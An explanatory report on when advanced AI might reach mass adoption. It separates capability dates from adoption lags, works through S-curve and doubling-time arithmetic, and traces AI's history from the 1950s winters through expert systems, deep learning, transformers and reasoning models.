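# When advanced AI might be in mass use, and what the pace of AI progress since the 1950s says about it

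## What counts as mass adoption of advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what normally takes human intelligence, such as following speech, playing chess or drafting a report. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. Most people today know it as generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. One example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Some forecasters expect advanced AI, which would be much more capable than today's systems, to be in general use by around 2040. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people do at a computer, at or above the level of skilled workers.

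It is hard to say whether those forecasts are right, partly because "adopted by 2040" can mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by over 100 experts, defines adoption as people or organisations starting to use a new technology in their operations or daily practices. By that definition, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week has adopted AI, and so has a law firm that drafts every contract with it. A forecast for 2040 could therefore be right about the first kind of use and wrong about the second.

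### How the systems work, and how people test them

Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which are programs made up of many small units of calculation arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights in a process called training. Developers feed the network examples, billions or trillions of them for a large model, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For the largest models, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

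Because an AI system's abilities come from training and not from a written specification, even its developers find them hard to predict and have to test the finished network. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of questions or tasks, which lets anyone compare systems' scores. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which good scores often overstate how useful a system is in real work, partly because test questions sometimes turn up in the training data. A system can therefore score well on a benchmark for some capability well before an employer could rely on it.

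### Four meanings of adoption

A forecaster who predicts mass adoption might mean any of the following, which run roughly from weak to strong.

1. Most adults use generative AI at all.
2. Most firms use AI in at least one function, such as customer service or accounting.
3. AI assists most work hours.
4. Advanced AI is in general use: most people and firms that work at computers use AI that can do most of that work.

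If mass adoption means that most adults use AI at all, working-age Americans have already reached it. In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of them used generative AI, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). This is a low bar, since anyone who reports using it, at work or outside work, counts as a user. Whether a majority uses AI also depends on who is counted. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 American adults, including pensioners, 49% used AI chatbots, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Bengio and colleagues think the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

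Measured adoption also depends on whether a survey counts firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals in another survey reported using generative AI for work. These figures can both be right, because a count of firms gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a national bank, and an employee may use a chatbot that the employer never bought. A prediction that most businesses will use AI is therefore different from a prediction that most workers will.

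The share of work hours assisted by AI measures depth of use, meaning how often and for how much of their work adopters use the technology. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) calculates it from two survey answers: how many workdays last week a person used generative AI, and how long they actively used it on those days, in bands from under 15 minutes to more than 4 hours. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, puts the share at only 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, when 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. If those users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assists roughly a sixth of their working time. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the same survey team, calls adoption "widespread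 but shallow" because fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the workers who perform them.

General use of advanced AI differs from the other three because advanced AI has to exist first. A country could reach 95% on any use with nothing better than the chatbots of 2026, so rising usage does not by itself bring advanced AI closer. The ranking from weak to strong is also only approximate. Advanced AI could spread to every office and still not assist most work hours, if enough of those hours went to driving lorries and nursing patients. It could also have enormous effects without being in general use, if a few large companies ran it on a vast scale while most small firms never used it.

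### Capability date and adoption lag

Any date for general use is the capability date plus the adoption lag. The capability date is when a system that can do the work first exists, and the adoption lag is the time from then until a stated share of users have it.

Two forecasters can agree about AI and still give very different dates for its mass adoption, because they expect firms to take it up at different speeds. Suppose a laboratory finishes the first system able to do most computer work in 2030. One forecaster expects firms to adopt it much as they would a software update, through subscriptions they already pay for, and predicts that half of them will be using it by 2035. The other expects this to take until 2050, because of liability, old databases and the need for managers to redesign every job around the system. If they were asked whether half of firms would be using the system by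 2040, the first would say yes and the second would say no.

Real forecasts can diverge in the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. They distinguish three stages: the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; widely used products and workflows include it; and its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. As evidence that the gaps between stages can be long, they cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first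 adoption. As evidence that AI may be quicker, they cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. But the ChatGPT figure measures how soon many people tried the technology, while the factory figure measures how soon it changed output. ChatGPT could therefore still take decades to change what firms produce.

People easily confuse capability with adoption, even when told to consider only capability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". As a group, the researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave even odds only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one of their guesses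 is that some respondents took adoption into account in the question about occupations despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their summary when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.

The date of mass adoption can be estimated by adding a lag to the date a capability arrives, though the two parts are not really independent. Firms that already pay for a weaker system may get the stronger one through the same contract, which would shorten the lag. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI would help with its own deployment. A developer may instead keep a system to itself for legal or strategic reasons, which would lengthen the lag and leave the public unaware that the capability exists. Separate estimates are still useful, if only because they require forecasters to state how long they expect firms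 to take to adopt the technology.

### The S-curve

A lag only makes sense with a share attached, since the first tenth of users and the last tenth may adopt decades apart. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off at some ceiling. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is the date in years, share(t) is the proportion of possible users who have adopted by then, and exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K and is growing fastest. A later t0 moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The speed r sets how steep the middle of the curve is. Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90% of K, or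 ten years if r is 0.44 and twenty if r is 0.22.

K, the curve's ceiling, is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. The FRED Blog reports that the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in roughly a year and three quarters. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% reaches half of all work hours around the end of 2036. A curve with a ceiling of 60% fits the points equally well but reaches half in 2040, and one with a ceiling of 40% never does. None of these is a useful forecast, because two self-reported figures are too little to base one on. Better data wouldn't remove the difficulty, however, because all S-curves look alike near the bottom, where growth is close to a steady percentage, and the ceiling can be seen only once growth has begun to slow.

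So any argument for a particular ceiling has to be based on something other than the early part of the curve, such as the nature of the work. The St. Louis Fed survey found no reported AI use for driving trucks or for collecting biological specimens from patients. That is some reason to put the ceiling for work hours below 100%, at least while AI is used only on screens, but it is no reason to put a low ceiling on computer work.

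### Doubling times

Measures of capability, unlike shares, have no obvious ceiling, and researchers often describe them by a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. To turn a doubling time of d days into growth per year, raise 2 to the power of 365/d:

growth factor per year = 2^(365/d)

The exponent is the number of doublings in a year. If a quantity doubles every two years, or 730 days, the exponent is one half and the quantity grows by a factor of 1.41, or 41%, each year. If it doubles every seven months, or about 213 days, it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year.

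Bengio and colleagues report that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents (systems that carry out many-step jobs with little supervision) can complete doubles every seven months. They also say that within a year these agents went from reliably doing some tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes to doing some that take about half an hour. That is a little more than a threefold rise, which is consistent with a seven-month doubling time.

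Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year and about 380-fold in five years. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year and about 33,000-fold in five. A thousandfold increase takes nearly six years at the slower rate and a little over three at the faster one. If advanced AI needed an improvement of that size, the choice between the two rates would move the capability date by about two and a half years, much less than the fifteen-year difference between the two invented forecasters' adoption lags.

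While a share of users is small, it also has a doubling time, about 0.69/r years on the logistic curve. It cannot keep doubling at that pace, and a share that has reached 62% cannot double again, however fast it grew before.

For the capability date, this report looks at the history of AI research since the 1950s, including the years when progress or funding stalled, and then at measured rates of progress and the record of earlier predictions. For the adoption lag, it looks at how long older technologies took to spread and how widely and deeply people use generative AI now. It then covers forecasts from experts and quantitative models, some of which concern capability, some adoption, and some an unstated mixture of the two. The argument over whether past progress is a good reason to expect more comes last, because nearly every forecast depends on an answer to it.

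## AI research from the 1950s to the early 1990s

Histories of AI often divide its first decades into two booms, each ending in an AI winter, a period when funding and interest fell sharply. The winters are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. If that account is right, the field stalled twice in under forty years, and a forecast for 2040 should perhaps allow for another stall.

But "stalled" can mean that funders spent less, that the public lost interest, or that researchers stopped making technical progress, and in these decades the three often happened separately. Backpropagation, the method that trains today's neural networks, became well known in 1986, when most computer science departments had given up on neural networks.

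### Dartmouth and the first programs

The field got its name from a 1955 grant application, in which a group of American researchers proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the workshop, and about ten people took part in 1956. The historian Thomas Haigh calls the term an "intellectual brand" in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). The term covered two quite different ways of building an intelligent machine.

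In the symbolic approach, programmers write facts as symbols and give the computer rules of logic for combining them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Clifford Shaw, used this approach to write a program that proved theorems. Such a program starts from given statements, applies the rules to produce new ones, and searches for a sequence of steps that ends in the theorem.

The other approach was to train a neural network. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, an image recognition experiment that the US military funded in the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). For example, it cannot learn to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on,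 because if each input's weight is large enough to trigger a response alone, the two together will also trigger one. Extra layers would remove this limit, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them.

Most of the money for AI research came from the US military. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. It didn't require competitive review or any promise of specific results, so researchers could follow their own interests for years. Haigh thinks relying on this money also made the field fragile, because AI research needed expensive computers, depended on a handful of sponsors and had almost nothing to sell.

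### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its sponsors. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine it, and the committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn a source text into a useful translation, with no human translating or editing. By that standard it found no machine translation of general scientific text and added that "none is in immediate prospect" (quoted in *ALPAC report*, a blog post by the translation company Pangeanic). Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee thought skilled people translated much better than machines and did not advocate spending on further research.

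Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that an interest in the field became almost shameful. A few projects survived, including one at Wayne State University. It is hard to say how much the cuts slowed the technology, because nobody can know what the unfunded projects would have found. The committee seems to have been right about the systems of 1966, and researchers had themselves promised fully automatic translation. But the committee was judging the near future, and the cuts lasted two decades.

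### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill for an outside view of AI. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician with no background in the field. Agar (2020) reports in *What is science for?* that he spent thirty-nine days on the review. It was less independent than it looked, because Agar shows that the SRC steered Lighthill at the outset. Haigh writes that its purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI.

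Lighthill's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) sorted the research into automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain, and robot-building, which its supporters justified as a bridge between the other two. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing results in the first two. Robot-building, in which he included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks around, discouraged him so much that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

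He singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion. This is the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a robot can take any of ten actions at each step and has to find a sequence that reaches its goal. If b is the number of choices at each step and d is the number of steps, the number of possible sequences is:

N = b^d

With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 possible plans of three steps, 10 billion of ten steps and a million billion of fifteen. A computer that checks a million plans a second would get through the ten-step plans in under three hours, but would need about 32 years for the fifteen-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the fifteen-step plans in under twelve days, but would need about 32 years for plans just three steps longer. Lighthill made this point about programs that prove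 theorems, where the growth in the number of possibilities soon cancelled the benefit of extra computer power.

The standard remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring most of the possibilities. If a heuristic cuts the actions to consider at each step from ten to three, there are only about 14 million plans of fifteen steps, and the slower computer checks them all in 14 seconds. But the heuristic may throw out the one plan that works. Lighthill objected that good heuristics came from people, so programs succeeded only when somebody had put in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. After about twenty-five years of work, chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and he credited even that mostly to the people who had worked out how to score a position.

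John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics to reduce it. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main subject, the structure of problem solving, whether by people or machines. Both men seem partly right, because heuristics did narrow particular searches, but nobody had found one that worked for problems in general. McCarthy admitted that some colleagues had been over-optimistic about this, and he called AI research "only moderately successful" so far.

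Lighthill's predictions were less reliable. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared completely out of reach, but Bell Labs began training neural networks on handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques.

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). An overview in a later online copy of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, though some research continued. Edinburgh also had problems of its own. Bushell describes quarrels there over administration and access to computers, and Richard Gregory, one of its leading scientists, had already left in 1970. Lighthill, who was hardly a neutral judge, later claimed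 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, as Agar notes.

### Whether the 1970s had a winter

American funders also cut their AI programmes. According to Haigh, one cause was that Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research with no direct military purpose, because of Vietnam-era worries about the military's power over universities. The agency became DARPA, with the D standing for Defense, and attached more conditions to its grants. A robot project at SRI, a research institute in California, lost its funding. The cuts are usually attributed to doubts about AI spreading from Britain, and the timing fits, but the new law would have hurt open-ended AI research even if Lighthill had never written his report.

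Haigh also argues that AI had no general winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, ACM's special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English texts throughout the decade.

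Membership is a weak measure of a field's health, though, because a graduate student who pays a small subscription counts as much as the head of a large laboratory. Computing as a whole was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 ten years later, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another article by Haigh, published in Communications of the ACM. That is growth of about 20% a year, close to SIGART's rate, so SIGART may have grown mainly because there were more computer scientists. But this wouldn't explain why it grew so much faster than ACM.

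More importantly, Haigh gives no figures for DARPA's spending on AI. He accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered, and suspects that they shaped how the field remembers the decade because their staff gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. His figures are good evidence that computer scientists' interest in AI kept growing, but they don't show that AI research had as much money as before, and in Britain it clearly had less.

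Technical work mostly continued, but in a new direction. Researchers had hoped to find powerful general methods of reasoning, but during the 1970s they concentrated on representing knowledge about particular subjects. The next boom grew out of that work.

### Expert systems

Lighthill had praised Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, as an excellent example of what detailed knowledge could do. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had developed it with the scientist Joshua Lederberg. Feigenbaum and his students then built other programs of the same type, which became known as expert systems. One of them, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

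An expert system consists of a set of if-then rules and an inference engine, which is a program that applies them. Here are three invented rules for checking a computer order:

- If the order includes a disk drive, it needs a disk controller.
- If the order needs a disk controller and the cabinet is full, add another cabinet.
- If the order has more than one cabinet, add a longer power cable.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and the cabinet is already full. The engine records that the order needs a controller. There is no room for the controller, so the engine adds another cabinet, and then a longer cable to reach it. It stops when no rule adds anything new. Knowledge engineers, who wrote such rules, began by interviewing experts. They then ran the system on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules, and asked the experts what to change.

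The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers to order, and XCON turned each customer's requirements into a configuration the factory could build. Haigh reports that the first version had 480 rules. Articles and textbooks of the time credited it with shortening deliveries by months, because DEC no longer needed a long review and testing process. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. That figure needs some caution because DEC was praising its own project, but it was the sort of evidence investors wanted. One founder remembered that about one new expert-system company a week soon appeared.

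Governments also invested in AI, partly because they feared Japanese competition. In the early 1980s the Japanese government backed the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present the project as a threat to the American economy, much as Japanese televisions and motorcycles had been. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored funding for AI about ten years after the Lighthill report, and Europe set up the ESPRIT research programme.

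DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency assumed that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision would be ready for large-scale military use once hardware improved, and it chose self-driving vehicles as a test. Unlike ARPA's early grants, the initiative came with a promise to Congress of specific applications.

### Why the boom ended

At a conference in 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott described what might happen if expectations stayed so high. The self-driving vehicles and Japan's project would fail, the new companies would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people already called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. McDermott thought his worst case was unlikely, but Haigh writes that it was happening by the end of the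 decade.

One problem was the cost of keeping the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total was about $6 million. That was easily worth paying to save $40 million, but a firm that hoped to save $2 million could not have afforded even half such a team. Haigh adds that companies that bought software to replace experts ended up hiring AI specialists, who were scarce and whose wages had risen.

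The rules also affected one another. A new product might need a new rule, which might conflict with an old one. There are 114,960 possible pairs among 480 rules and more than 11 million among 4,800. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and a conflict may involve more than two rules.

Outside a narrow domain, it was often impossible to write down all the knowledge a system needed. *Between the Booms* illustrates this with the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To see that "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program would have to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. XCON didn't need such general knowledge because its task was confined to DEC's own products. Doug Lenat tried to supply it through Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth would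 take one person about 2,000 years, and hoped the program could then learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Cyc received more than $500 million and has grown to 30 million rules, but that it never learned the rest by reading, partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent store of knowledge.

The market for Lisp machines began to collapse in 1987, partly because general-purpose computers were improving faster. Lisp was a popular programming language for AI, but ordinary computers of the early 1980s ran it slowly, so two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Cheaper general-purpose workstations then became fast enough to run the same programs. Disappointment with expert systems also hurt sales, but progress in ordinary chips would probably have ended the business anyway.

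At the end of the same year, DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle. The agency's speech recognition work had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure. DARPA shifted its focus to high-performance numerical computing. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the breakthrough its planners had hoped for.

This time interest fell along with funding. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and, according to Haigh, reached its lowest point around 1999. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* article that reported slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry. But AI courses stayed in the curriculum, and in South Korea both publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

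### Technical work during the slumps

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature* paper that made backpropagation famous. It showed how to train a network with several layers, a problem that work on the perceptron had left unsolved. The algorithm starts from an error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error and changing each one slightly to reduce it. Neural network research was still in a slump, although expert systems were at their height that year. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and neural networks had vanished from the main AI textbooks.

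Speech recognition advanced in a similar way through the 1970s and 1980s. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of language and instead used large amounts of text to calculate how likely one word was to follow another. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM extended the method to translation in the late 1980s, about twenty years after ALPAC. Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities, set out in his 1988 book, also spread during the second slump.

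IBM did not regard Jelinek's project as AI, and neural network researchers often preferred to call their work "machine learning". Counts of AI grants, conferences or newspaper articles therefore leave out some of the most important work of the period. They also do not measure what was holding that work back. Jelinek's group needed more data and much faster computers, and both were coming for reasons that had little to do with AI's reputation.

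### Causes, and a sample of two

Case histories can show how particular decisions came about. It is fairly clear, for example, that the ALPAC report led to the loss of American funding for machine translation, and that DEC needed maintenance staff. Case histories are much worse at showing how much each cause mattered, because several usually came at once. In 1973 the Lighthill report coincided with the new restrictions on ARPA, and in the late 1980s poor results coincided with federal budget cuts and cheaper workstations.

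Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began with ambitious ideas that many people doubted, and start-ups with university connections sold both at about the same time. But relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Bold claims alone therefore don't explain why expert systems collapsed. The more important difference was probably that most companies could not build up the skills to use expert systems well. Such an adoption problem could hold back a technology even while its capabilities were improving.

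The slumps were also partly linked, because Lighthill's critical review of AI cited an earlier critical American review of machine translation as evidence. And nearly all the detailed history comes from the United States and Britain.

Even if the two AI winters usually cited count as separate events, they are too few to establish how often slumps happen. If slumps arrive at random, at a constant average rate, two in the 37 years from 1956 to 1993 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any average from one every 5 years to one every 150 years. If Haigh is right that only the second was a general slump, the range is from one every 7 years to one every 1,500 years.

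## AI from the early 1990s to 2026

In the early 1990s it was still hard to raise money for anything called artificial intelligence, but the data and faster computers that statistical methods needed were becoming available.

### Statistical methods and Deep Blue

By about 1992, researchers who worked on language had largely replaced hand-written grammar rules with statistics, according to Thomas Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM. In speech recognition, for example, a program has to find the most probable words given a sound. It can do this by multiplying two probabilities:

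P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(sound | words) is the chance that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and P(words) is how common the words are in ordinary text. "A pair of shoes" and "a pear of shoes" sound the same, so P(sound | words) is the same for both, but P(words) is higher for the first because "a pair of" turns up far more often in any large collection of text. The program can therefore pick the right phrase by counting phrases in a lot of text, without any facts about fruit or shoes.

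In 1984, IBM's mainframe needed a night to transcribe each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech with programs such as Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Google's search engine, launched in 1998, also relied on counting, ranking web pages partly by how many other pages linked to them. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by searching millions of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clue.

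Much of this work attracted little notice as AI, but chess was an exception. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue searched through possible moves, as chess programs had since the 1950s, but its specially built chips examined about 200 million positions a second, and chess experts had helped tune the formula that scored them. Lighthill had rated the programs of 1973 at county club level, so chess programs had improved despite the combinatorial explosion. But the method was hard to reuse because it relied on a short list of legal moves and an undisputed winner, which tasks such as translation lack.

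### AlexNet and deep learning

Neural networks remained marginal in AI until the 2010s. The standard AI textbook of the mid-1990s, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covered them in one of its 27 chapters. An early sign of change came in 2009, when Geoffrey Hinton started a summer project on speech transcription at Microsoft. Within months, Haigh reports, Hinton and two graduate students had matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

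In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs made five guesses at the main object in each photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet combined data, hardware and a type of network that already existed. ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, which people had sorted by hand into 1,000 categories. The team trained the network on two graphics processors, cheap video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once, as training requires. The network was convolutional, a type that Yann LeCun had used for handwritten digits.

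In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights slides across the image and responds to the same feature wherever it occurs. For an image 200 pixels square, a unit connected to every pixel needs 40,000 weights, and the network has to learn to detect an edge separately in each position. A sliding grid five pixels square needs only 25 weights to detect that edge anywhere. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

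Backpropagation had been famous for 26 years by then, so AlexNet's success suggests that neural networks had mainly lacked data and computing power. The investment boom that followed eventually outgrew the one in expert systems. Deep learning, which means training networks with many layers, soon spread to speech, translation and games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its developers had improved it partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and an algorithm makes those that led to a reward more likely. For AlphaGo, the reward was for winning.

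### Transformers and scale

People had to label the photographs used to train AlexNet. Training a network to predict the next word of a text needs no such labels, because the text already contains the answer. The web held a huge amount of text, but the language networks of the time processed it one word at a time, which made it hard to divide the work among many chips.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage at once during training. It uses attention, a mechanism that came from earlier work on translation. For each word, the network scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes in information from those words in those proportions. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a trained network might give "ball" 80% of the attention for "it" and "dog" 5%.

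OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but over 100 times as many weights. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples. If a user typed three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 could supply the French, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate.

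Scaling up worked partly because almost any ability can help to predict text. A network that can add will predict the number after "17 + 25 =" more reliably than one that has only stored common sums. A larger network can represent more such patterns, and more text contains more of them. The gains were also predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) roughly as follows:

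L = a / C^0.05

Ten times as much training compute lowers a model's loss by about 11%, whether the model is small or large. Developers could therefore estimate the improvement before they paid for it, and could see that each further 11% would take ten times as much compute as the last. This relationship does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which ones would.

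In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 trained further on people's judgements of its answers. The underlying method was more than two years old, but anyone could now use it by typing ordinary questions.

### The slowdown in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2024 Reuters and other news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were giving smaller gains than AI companies had expected. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

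The figures that OpenAI published two years later partly support those reports. They give each model's log-perplexity, another name for its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers repeat this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text that the model did not train on, and average the logarithms:

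log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens rose from 37% to 40%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training.

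Some of the missing progress may be measurement error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected figure could hide a real improvement. But even with a generous correction, pretraining would still have played only a small part in what happened next.

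### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, two months before the reports of a slowdown. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained that sugar appears dark in coffee. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee beans.

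Developers often train such a model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model might write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, three of which reach the right answer. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make steps like those in the three solutions more likely. The finished model also gives better answers when it has more time to write, so developers can use extra computing power on a hard question without training a bigger model.

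Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect these gains because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the same post, gives the figures for several OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

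| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so better pretraining still seems to have helped. But o1 gained about 15 points over GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss. The reports of late 2024 were therefore roughly right about pretraining but a poor guide to AI as a whole.

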